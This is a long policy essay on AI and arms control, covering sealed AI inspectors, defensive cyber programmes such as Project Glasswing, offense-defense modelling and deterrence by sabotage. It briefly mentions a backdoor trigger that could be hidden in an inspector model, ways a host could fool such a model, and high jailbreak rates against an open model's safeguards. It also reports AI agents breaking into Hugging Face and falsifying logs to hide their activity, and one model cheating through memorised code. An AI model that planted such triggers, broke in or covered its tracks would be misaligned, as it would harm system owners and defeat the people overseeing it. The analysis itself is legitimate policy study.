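Rivals can no longer test these methods through nuclear arms control, at least for now. The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*). It was the last binding agreement that let the United States and Russia check each other's long-range nuclear forces.

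### Who builds the inspector

If an American company trained the model, Beijing may suspect that the company taught it to overlook American violations. Washington would have the same worry about a Chinese model. Publishing the weights helps only a little because, as Vaynman points out, the algorithms inside a neural network are a black box even to its makers. Studying the weights can't rule out a hidden instruction that takes effect only when the model sees a certain phrase.

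The two sides could each supply a model and run both. Suppose each model wrongly flags an honest company 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. If a flag from either model counts, false alarms rise to almost 10%, and either country could rig its model to make false accusations. If both models have to agree, false alarms fall to 0.25%, but either country could rig its model to clear its own cheats. People would have to settle disagreements. The errors wouldn't be fully independent, particularly if Chinese companies have trained their models on the answers of American ones.

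The hardware raises the same suspicion, since either Nvidia or Huawei would probably have made the chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on a chip's own features. Random sampling, as used in ordinary quality control, is a partial answer. If the supplier delivers ten identical machines, the other side can choose one at random to use and take the other nine apart. A supplier that had rigged one machine would get it into service 10% of the time and be caught the other 90%. This works only if taking a machine apart reveals the tampering, and for a modern chip it may not. Baker and colleagues list matching a finished chip to its published design as a research problem.

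### Errors and deception

An honest host would also suffer from mistakes. If the inspector answers 240 questions a year and wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false accusation that year is 91%. Coe and Vaynman's model mostly ignores false alarms, but they note that more frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. A reported violation should therefore start an investigation, with penalties only after people have confirmed the finding.

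The erased memory makes that investigation difficult, because the accuser has a verdict but no evidence to support it. Vaynman writes that accusations based on secret intelligence sound like "just trust us", and a one-word answer from a destroyed computer would be even less convincing. The two governments could instead keep an encrypted record, each holding half of the key, and open it only when they disagree. That would protect secrets less well than erasure, since a rival might make accusations just to get the record opened.

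Deliberate deception is harder to handle than honest error. Vaynman reports research in which small changes to an image led AI systems to mistake a sloth for a racing car, and stickers on a street sign had a similar effect. At a 2019 event held by DARPA, the American military's research agency, Hava Siegelmann said people in the field felt that attacks were much easier to design than defences. Both sides can examine the inspection model beforehand, so a host that wants to cheat can practise on its own copy. Even if only one disguise in 1,000 works, the host can test thousands in private and use one that worked.

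The inspectors could choose at random, on the day of the inspection, from several models that the host has already examined. To cheat, the host would then have to fool all of them. This makes cheating harder without ruling it out, and cheating would be easiest for the country with the stronger AI. That country could prepare its records with a much newer model than the inspecting one, which would have to be old enough for both sides to have studied it thoroughly.

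### Better monitoring and better spying

In 2021 Vaynman judged that AI would make arms agreements less likely, even though it improves monitoring. A country hosting inspectors used to know roughly which details it had to hide. An adversary with good AI might combine many individually harmless details from an inspection into something valuable, so the host can no longer tell what is safe to show. The adversary could try to reassure the host by explaining how its AI works, but that would expose its abilities.

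Her argument applies mainly to AI that the monitoring state owns and uses at home. A sealed inspector sends home only its answers, and if the two sides chose an open model, both already know how it works. This seems a good reply for secrets inside the computer, but it doesn't cover the other information an inspection regime collects, such as lists of data centres, chip serial numbers and power records. Each government could use its own AI to study these as closely as it liked.

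Some of that information is dangerous to reveal, however it is handled. Vaynman gives the example of a treaty that reveals where a state's military bases are, which also gives the other side a list of targets. A chip registry would do the same for data centres, and a rival that feared losing the race might want to sabotage them. The sealed inspector can let states safely answer more questions about models and data, but how much a registry can safely reveal depends on how much damage an attacker could do with the addresses, most of which it could get from satellites anyway.

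Each government also decides how much inspection it will accept, and it can change its mind. Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the late 1980s partly because they had concluded the military was using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. Nobody can schedule such a moment, and if engineers waited for one before starting to design a sealed inspector, it would probably be ready too late.

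Baker and colleagues therefore want governments and companies to pay for research, run pilot schemes and invite experts to attack the results. A first trial could use an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. If its weights leaked from the sealed room, the engineers could study the failure without having exposed any secrets, because the weights are already public.

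## Getting defensive services into use before rivals catch up

Nobody has built a sealed AI inspector yet, but other defensive AI services already exist. In 2026 Anthropic tried to get one into wide use before other companies could build equally capable tools that attackers could use. The United States couldn't use its nuclear monopoly this way between 1945 and 1949. It could threaten to bomb a country that attacked it, but an atomic bomb couldn't intercept an aircraft, find a hidden reactor or repair anything.

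### What defensive services can do

In cyber security, one model can do most of the work. It reads a program's code for flaws, builds a working attack (an exploit) to prove that a flaw is real, and drafts a fix.

Models can also help during an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight them off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A bank used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

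Services in other fields are less developed. Public health laboratories already sequence genetic material from sewage to track known viruses. An AI system could search the same data for sequences that match nothing known, and perhaps raise the alarm before doctors notice an unusual group of patients. For monitoring, intelligence agencies use AI to sort satellite images, and software can recognise many large training runs when the operator is honest.

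Cyber security is the best test of whether a leader can use its months of advantage for protection, because it is the field where a leading company has openly tried to do so.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but did not sell it to the public, because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Instead, it gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* lists technology companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia among the first partners, along with the bank JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and security firms such as CrowdStrike. Anthropic set aside $100 million in usage credits for the work. It invited about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding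 Project Glasswing* (2026).

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

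Some security experts were unimpressed by Project Glasswing. Bruce Schneier's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called it "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic withholds them because describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. That is a good reason, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the company's claims. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) also reported that researchers could find many of the same bugs without such models.

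Part of this dispute comes from the difference between finding weaknesses in code and exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* concludes that Mythos Preview was a big jump in exploiting them, while Schneier was writing about finding them. He could be right that other models find flaws about as well, and Anthropic could still be right that Mythos Preview would have been unusually dangerous in the wrong hands.

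### How long the head start lasted

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 computers. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also done so by early May, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic's lead over another American company on this test therefore lasted about a month.

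Chinese models took longer. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which finished the attack in one of ten attempts (CAISI, 2026). The best American models finished it in six or seven. The simulated network has no human defenders and sets off no alarms, so finishing the attack shows only that a model can attack a small, badly protected network once inside.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well as a four-month-old American model on 70 short tasks and a seven-month-old one on simulated networks. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

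AISI warned that its estimate did not predict when an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview. Z.ai came close in August with GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's own tests, which Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks because of the cyber risk. If the head start ended around the end of August, its length depended on when each group got Mythos Preview:

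| Group | Access to Mythos Preview | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | From 24 February | About 6 months |
| First 50 or so partners | From early April | Nearly 5 months |
| About 150 more organisations | June at the earliest | 3 months at most |
| Everyone else | None | None |

The last row is a little harsh, because other defenders could use public models, and by July four of these had finished AISI's simulated attack. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, which ordinary customers can't do.

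GLM-5.3 may also be weaker than its 50 successes suggest. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined in a flaw-finding test. A model that relies on memorised code would probably do worse against unfamiliar software.

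### From finding flaws to repairing them

Finding a flaw protects nobody by itself. Someone has to confirm it, tell the people who maintain the software, and write a correction, which users then have to install. Anthropic's figures for open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, show how few flaws had reached the repair stage by 22 May:

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
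|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people so far | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

People confirmed 62.4% of the flaws they checked as serious. If that rate holds for the rest, the 6,202 estimated flaws include about 3,870 real ones. Volunteers and companies had repaired 75 in the six and a half weeks since the programme began, or about 12 a week. At that speed the rest would take

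(3,870 − 75) ÷ 12 ≈ 316 weeks, or about six years

They would have had to repair about 270 a week, roughly 23 times as many, to finish by the end of August, 14 weeks later.

The six-year figure is too pessimistic. Most of the reported flaws were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually have before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic thought it had missed some unannounced repairs. But even if the true pace soon rose tenfold, to 120 repairs a week, the work would last until the end of the year, four months after GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download. Anthropic was also still scanning, so the list of flaws was growing.

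Counting flaws of every severity gives a similar result. Openwall (2026), an open-source security site, quotes Anthropic's public count for the same day, which lists 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects and 97 known to be repaired.

Maintainers took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw, though that average probably leaves out the hardest cases, which nobody had repaired yet. By convention, finders then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the fix. The two periods add up to about two months, well within even a four-month head start. The problem is the backlog of flaws waiting for repair. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and they were already receiving a flood of poor reports written with AI when some asked Anthropic to slow down.

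Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Maintainers received reports from a stronger model but repaired far fewer. This suggests that paying and assisting maintainers would protect more people than giving them a better tool for finding flaws. Anthropic has begun to support a project that does this, but a government could spend much more.

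Users can also be slow to install fixes. Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows on 14 March 2017. Fifty-nine days later, a worm called WannaCry used the same flaw to disrupt hospitals across England. AI gives attackers a better chance of exploiting a flaw before users install the fix. Anthropic's researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about a newly disclosed flaw in the Chrome browser and another known flaw. The model combined the two flaws into a working attack on one type of computer in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40.

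Some equipment will never get a security patch. Hospital scanners, factory controllers and home routers can stay in service for many years after their makers stop supporting them. Owners can disconnect these machines from the internet, monitor the traffic around them or replace them, but replacing them all would take far longer than any current estimate of the AI lead. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on a particular patch, such as safer default settings, two-factor authentication and detailed logs.

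### Whether selling the tools arms attackers

Commercial distribution is the fastest way to reach the millions of organisations that own vulnerable software. It also avoids the arbitrary gaps left when a company chooses its partners. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, had access to Mythos Preview, while CISA, which helps protect American infrastructure, did not. The NSA also develops attack tools, and the makers of WannaCry used one it had lost.

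The launch partners listed above are all based in the United States. Their software is used worldwide, so people in other countries benefit when the partners fix it, but a power company in Indonesia couldn't use Mythos Preview to check its own systems. Z.ai makes a similar argument for openness. It wants cyber defence tools to reach open-source developers and small teams, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen.

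A model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for criminals, which is the main argument against distributing such models widely. In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with strong cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Safeguards reduce this risk only if they are hard to bypass. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same methods failed against Claude, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison.

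Even a well-guarded model may not help attackers and defenders equally. A program's owner usually has its full code and the right to change it, and can search for flaws before release. Once the owner fixes a flaw and users install the fix, no attacker can exploit it. But an attacker needs only one way in and can choose the weakest target. Because the speed of repair matters more than who has the better model, wide distribution probably helps defenders more at a large software company that repairs its products in days, and attackers more at a hospital with 15-year-old scanners.

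There is little evidence so far of the harm Brockman feared. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted on 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the model's weights, that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But victims often don't know which model an attacker used, and a month is a short time. Glasswing may also have fixed some of the flaws that criminals would have used.

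American AI companies now sell different versions of their models to different customers. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with cyber safeguards, and offers Mythos 5, the same model without them, only to organisations it has vetted. OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to governments in April and loosened the restrictions on its successor in June. In September it withheld Astra's strongest cyber functions from general customers. It also runs a programme for defenders.

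Holding back the most dangerous skills may also make them harder to copy. Kimi K3 took full control of its target in none of 41 exploit tests, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, which would contain few advanced attacks because Claude refuses such requests. If so, the restriction delayed rivals only briefly, since within weeks Z.ai released a model that could carry out some of these attacks.

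Z.ai's own figures suggest that the ability to exploit flaws is still worth restricting. GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 scored almost the same at finding flaws, but GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% at exploiting them, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. If those unverified scores are right, American companies give their rivals little new ability by selling tools that find flaws. Defenders sometimes need exploits too, to show a sceptical manager that a flaw is urgent, which is one reason to give trusted defenders more access than the public.

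### What would remain after the lead

A defensive service is entrenched if others adopt it, rely on it and keep using it after the leader loses its advantage. Software repairs last longest. For example, a corrected flaw in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, protects both Chinese and American computers without further work from Anthropic. But for the same reason, the repair gives Washington no influence over anyone's behaviour.

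Services that need constant updates, such as scanning new code or detecting attacks, could give the leading country some influence. Suppose the United States offered them to countries that accepted inspections of their data centres. A country that left the regime would lose the services, so one whose hospitals and banks relied on them would have a reason to stay.

The United States signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949, less than five months before the first Soviet nuclear test ended its atomic monopoly, and its promise to defend its allies outlasted that monopoly by decades. In 1953, four years after the monopoly ended, the United States announced Atoms for Peace, a programme that supplied research reactors and fuel to countries that promised to use them peacefully and accepted checks. Lasting security arrangements may therefore depend less on a lead than on offering something other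 countries want and can't easily get elsewhere.

American cyber services may not meet that test for long. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 flaws it identified in 269 open-source projects. Anthropic's count in May covered a similar number of projects, though the counts come from different months and the companies may count flaws differently. Chinese models are also cheaper, which would matter to a poor country that wants to test its own networks every week. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

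Customers also have to believe that the service will continue. After Washington's June order took Fable 5 offline, the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reported concern about relying on American AI. An open-weight model doesn't carry this risk, because its developer can't withdraw it. This is a problem for a government that wants to use defensive services to enforce rules, because its influence comes from the threat to withdraw them, and that threat gives other countries a good reason not to depend on them.

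One way around this is for Washington to fix in advance the only grounds for withdrawing a defensive service, such as a confirmed refusal to admit inspectors, and to let another country hold a working copy of the system. Washington could no longer cut off a customer over an unrelated quarrel, but it could still threaten to cut off one that broke the regime's rules. More countries might sign up as a result.

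A joint clearing house for software flaws might last longer still. American and Chinese companies are both searching for flaws in open-source software that the whole world uses, and volunteers must handle both sets of reports. A common body could remove duplicates, check the flaws and pay for repairs. It would be useful because everyone reported to it, whichever country had the best model that year.

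Whoever ran a defensive service that searches for software flaws would hold a list of ways to break into the world's computers. In May, Anthropic alone knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to the people who could repair them. Chinese officials would want to know who else could read such a list, particularly as the NSA already had the model that found those flaws.

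## Building defences without alarming rivals

A government that knows of thousands of unrepaired software flaws can fix them on its own computers and use them to break into everyone else's. Chinese officials can't tell from outside whether Washington will only make repairs, and it would be rash to assume so. This is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind.

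### Jervis's two questions

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), gives the standard account of why states struggle to defend themselves without alarming rivals. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but a state rarely has such an option. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a strong navy before the First World War, the British saw it purely as a weapon against them.

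Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway near the Persian-Afghan border. It considers what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favours building. It does not mention the possibility that neither would build.

Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. He only ranks the possible outcomes, but made-up scores show how this works. Suppose a state gives 4 points to an arms agreement that both sides keep, 3 to cheating while the other side complies, 2 to having both sides cheat, and 1 to complying while the other side cheats. If it thinks the other side will comply with probability *p*, complying is the better choice when

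4p + 1(1 − p) ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p)

That requires *p* to be at least 50%. Changing one score at a time changes how much trust the state needs:

| Situation | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| Scores as above | 50% |
| The other side's cheating would be a disaster (−5 instead of 1) | 88% |
| The other side's cheating would hardly matter (1.9 instead of 1) | 9% |
| Life without an agreement is comfortable (3 instead of 2) | 67% |

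Good defences can make agreements easier. A country whose power grid would survive a surprise cyberattack can sign a treaty with a rival it barely trusts. But a country that feels safe without an agreement has less reason to sign one, and Jervis warns that a state that becomes safe by being much stronger than the others can use that safety to exploit them.

He uses two questions to judge how severe the dilemma is. Is it easier to attack or to defend? And can states tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones? Together they give four cases:

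| | Rivals can tell defence from attack | Rivals can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence is easier** | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone | Some suspicion, but modest forces are enough for everyone |
| **Attack is easier** | Dangerous, but aggressors give themselves away by what they build | Most dangerous: even peaceful states have a reason to strike first |

### The atomic monopoly in Jervis's cases

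The atomic monopoly mostly fits the most dangerous case, because nobody had a defence against the bomb, and a bomb the Americans kept to deter the Soviet army looked the same as one kept for a surprise attack. Civilian reactors were ambiguous too.

Attack was less dominant in 1946 than this suggests, since the United States could not have defeated the Soviet Union with the roughly ten bombs it had. Its advantage grew as it built more.

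The Atomic Development Authority would have changed the answer to one of Jervis's questions, whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Attack would still have been easier than defence, but an aggressor would have revealed itself by running its own dangerous nuclear plant.

### AI services one by one

AI services don't all belong in the same case:

| Service | Whom it helps | Can a rival tell what it is for? |
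|---|---|---|
| Published software repair | Everyone who installs it | Yes |
| Tool that finds software flaws | Attackers and defenders | No |
| Tool that writes working attacks | Mostly attackers, but also testers | No |
| Attack detection on a country's own networks | Defenders | Mostly |
| Screening sewage for new diseases | Defenders | Yes |
| Vaccine against a virus that hasn't appeared yet | Defenders, or an attacker protecting its own people | No |
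| Analysis of satellite images | Inspectors, or anyone targeting missiles | No |

Repairing software is the most reassuring of these defences, but only if the leader publishes the repair. A government that fixed its own computers without disclosing the flaw would be protected from it and could still use it to attack rivals.

AI analysis of satellite images could threaten rivals, because a system that could find illegal missile launchers for treaty inspectors could also find legal ones for an air force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, list the ability to locate submarines and mobile launchers among the AI "superweapons" that might undermine nuclear deterrence.

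### When more spending helps defence

Whether attack or defence is easier can also change as both sides spend more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, a 2019 article by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, models land invasions and cyberattacks. Its results suggest that extra investment on both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

A simplified version of the cyber case shows why. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. The attackers can use the flaws they find and the defenders miss:

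usable flaws = N × p × (1 − p)

This assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. If they repair only a fraction *f*, the last term becomes (1 − fp). For a program with 100 flaws:

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

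If defenders repair every flaw they find, the danger peaks when attackers and defenders each find half the flaws, then declines as both find more. If defenders repair half or less of what they find, better tools on both sides always help the attackers. By May 2026, maintainers had repaired only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, though that was an early count.

Even the bottom of the middle column isn't very safe, because an attacker may need only one flaw. With an average of one usable flaw left, there is a 63% chance that at least one exists. But the calculation may overstate the risk, since similar AI models probably find many of the same flaws, which would leave fewer that only the attackers know about.

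The formula also shows how a lead in defensive tools looks to a rival. Suppose both countries use the same program, which has 100 flaws. The leader finds 90% of them, the rival finds 50%, and each repairs only its own copy. The rival can use 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 flaws against the leader, while the leader can use 100 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 against the rival. Even if the leader wanted only to protect itself, it has nine times as many flaws it can use. If it published all its repairs and the rival installed them, it could no longer use any of those 45 flaws, but it would be just as well protected.

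### Missile defence

Missile defence is a closer precedent than the atomic monopoly because it was purely protective and still frightened the other side. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Jervis observes that such mutual deterrence makes cooperation easier, much as strong defences do, because neither side gains by attacking.

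A missile shield would undermine deterrence. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and one of them builds a system that can stop 100. The shield would do little against a full attack, since 900 warheads would get through. But if the side with the shield struck first and destroyed 90% of its rival's warheads, the shield could stop all 100 that the rival had left to retaliate with.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defensive sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. Both governments had agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

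President Reagan wanted to escape this arrangement. In 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme meant to make nuclear missiles obsolete, and he later offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union. When he repeated the offer at Reykjavik in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev answered that he couldn't take it seriously while the Americans refused to share even oil equipment and dairy machinery. The two leaders came close to agreeing on huge cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over limits on testing missile defences.

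Nobody managed to build the shield, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite this failure as evidence that attack can stay dominant despite heavy spending. But the programme still got in the way of an agreement, so a defence can alarm a rival even if it never works, as long as the rival believes it might work one day.

China would probably give a similar answer to an American offer to share defensive AI while Washington restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced.

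However, software is easier to hand over than a missile shield. The shield Reagan offered to share didn't exist, and Soviet engineers would have had to build it at vast expense, whereas Chinese engineers can download a software patch today and check that it works.

### Drexler's case for stability, and a reply

Drexler's AI-stable world is meant to be the safest of Jervis's four cases, where strong defences remove the reason to fear a rival. He also relies on deterrence. In his 2018 talk he pointed out that anyone trying to take over the world would have to overthrow the Chinese government, and that China would respond to a credible attempt. If several powers have AI services of similar quality, each should expect the others to stop any takeover it attempted.

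Critics reply that one secret advance could end this balance. Suppose American engineers found a way to make chips that run AI models far more efficiently, and the government classified the method. The United States would pull ahead in hardware, then use that hardware for research and pull ahead in software too. Even if the software leaked, nobody else would have the chips to run it.

Better hardware would be a slow way to break the balance, though. Suppose the leader's stock of chips normally doubles every nine months, and every new chip becomes ten times as powerful as the existing ones. The leader would have 1.7 times the computing power it would otherwise have had after one month, and 5.5 times after nine months. Meanwhile, foreign factories and suppliers would be handling the new design, and some of them would probably notice. A better algorithm is more worrying because it could run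 on all the leader's existing chips within days, and no supplier would need to know about it.

Drexler's answer to surprises is a margin of safety. This works for a whole society guarding against a terrorist group or a rogue AI system, but not for two rival states, because they can't both have far more resources than the other. Between rivals, the kind of stability he describes depends on whether defence takes far fewer resources than attack, and nobody knows whether it does for software or biology.

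Equal strength wouldn't guarantee peace either. If AI planners predicted to both governments that whoever struck first would win, each would have a reason to strike before the other. Many hostile acts also fall well short of conquest, so it is hard to say in advance which ones other states should punish. Drexler's argument is more convincing about where states should want to end up than about whether they will get there when one of them starts with a lead.

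### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that doesn't trust the leader's intentions might attack its AI projects instead. Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (now head of AI at Meta) argue that any state making a bid for AI dominance should expect rivals to sabotage it, and that this threat already restrains everyone. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

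Their reasoning is that a rival would see danger whether the project went well or badly. If the leader lost control of a very powerful AI, everybody would be at risk, and if it kept control, it could dominate everybody. The rival's options would rise in severity:

1. Spies read the company's messages and break into its employees' devices.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
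3. Hackers openly attack data centres and power plants, or delete code.
4. Missiles or bombs hit data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Secret sabotage is attractive because training runs often go wrong by themselves, so engineers might blame bad luck. Defending against sabotage would be very hard. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

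If the argument is right, a leader can be restrained without a treaty, which matters when a lead lasts about six months and negotiations take years. In 1946, by contrast, Soviet spies could copy the work at Los Alamos, but Moscow had no realistic way to stop American bomb production. An AI leader that is vulnerable to sabotage therefore has a stronger reason to bargain than Truman had.

One criticism is that the threat of sabotage has no clear trigger. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI progress is gradual, and a rival may not learn about a model that a company uses only internally. Sabotage could come too late or hit a harmless project.

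Sabotage may also achieve little. Companies regularly save their models during training, so ruining a three-month run would set the leader back by at most about three months, unless the attackers also damaged its buildings or power supply. Hendrycks and colleagues compare secret sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. A rival would have to keep attacking, and every attack would risk discovery and retaliation.

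The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear deterrence has so far worked without an attack, but deterrence by sabotage requires a state to attack before anyone has harmed it, which gives both sides a reason to act early. The paper mentions that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964, which suggests that rivals sometimes tolerate a development they find very threatening.

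Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the arrangement needs maintenance. They want governments to agree on what each step of escalation means, to build data centres far from cities, and to promise not to fortify them, much as the 1972 treaty limited missile shields. Governments would have to negotiate these promises and check to some extent that they are kept, so the arrangement saves less time than it first appears to.

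Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with the defensive services a leader would want to build. The paper notes that a spy could get into most AI companies with one unknown flaw in Slack or an iPhone. Apple is using Anthropic's model to find and repair flaws like that. If the repairs succeed, they will protect hospitals and banks, but they will also reduce a rival's ability to stop a project it fears. Beijing might view a leader that made itself immune to sabotage much as Moscow viewed a country with a missile shield.

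### Sharing, inspection and limits

A leader could reassure its rival by sharing its defensive services, letting the rival inspect them, or limiting what the services can reach. The right remedy depends on the service.

Sharing works best for repairs. Publishing them closes the leader's secret ways into the rival's systems, and the rival can verify each repair for itself. Handing over the tool that found the flaws is riskier, because the rival could use it against countries that are slow to make repairs. It would also give up part of the lead. A reasonable compromise is to share the repairs quickly and the tools later. The leader's intelligence agencies would probably object to losing opportunities for spying.

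Inspection suits services whose purpose depends on how their owners use them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states open their data centres enough to show which ones only serve ordinary customers, and they compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed planes over each other's territory. They also favour AI inspectors that report only a verdict. But an owner can switch a flaw-finding service from defence to attack by typing a new instruction, so a single visit reveals little about later use. Inspectors would need continuous records of what the service did.

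Limits on where the leader uses its defensive AI would resemble the 1972 treaty's cap on interceptors. The leader could promise to run its flaw-finding service only on software whose owners have agreed, or not to use image analysis on areas where a rival's missile submarines patrol. The treaty was easy to check because satellites could see launchers and large radars. Satellites can't observe how software is used, so limits on AI would probably require inspection. The exception is a limit on scanning foreign networks, because the owners of those networks can sometimes detect the scanning themselves.

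Publishing repairs is the only one of these measures that a leader could begin immediately, without a treaty or much trust on either side. But it wouldn't reassure a rival about satellite analysis or AI research itself, where the leader's gains are harder to share.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far, the two governments have chosen a more modest form of reassurance by agreeing to talk. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid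 AI tensions* that the type of incident and the content of the notifications are both unclear.

Incidents in 2026 show how the channel between Washington and Beijing could be used. Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs to hide what they were doing. If something similar happened to a Chinese ministry, officials there could easily mistake an accident for the early stages of sabotage. A quick message from Washington might prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it.

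Analysts disagree about what the channel should cover. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would include deliberate attacks as well as accidents, and thinks anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations published on Substack, proposes leaving clearly hostile acts by states to other channels. It also calls for a voluntary arrangement that gives neither side an advantage and that officials use regularly, so that it works in an emergency.

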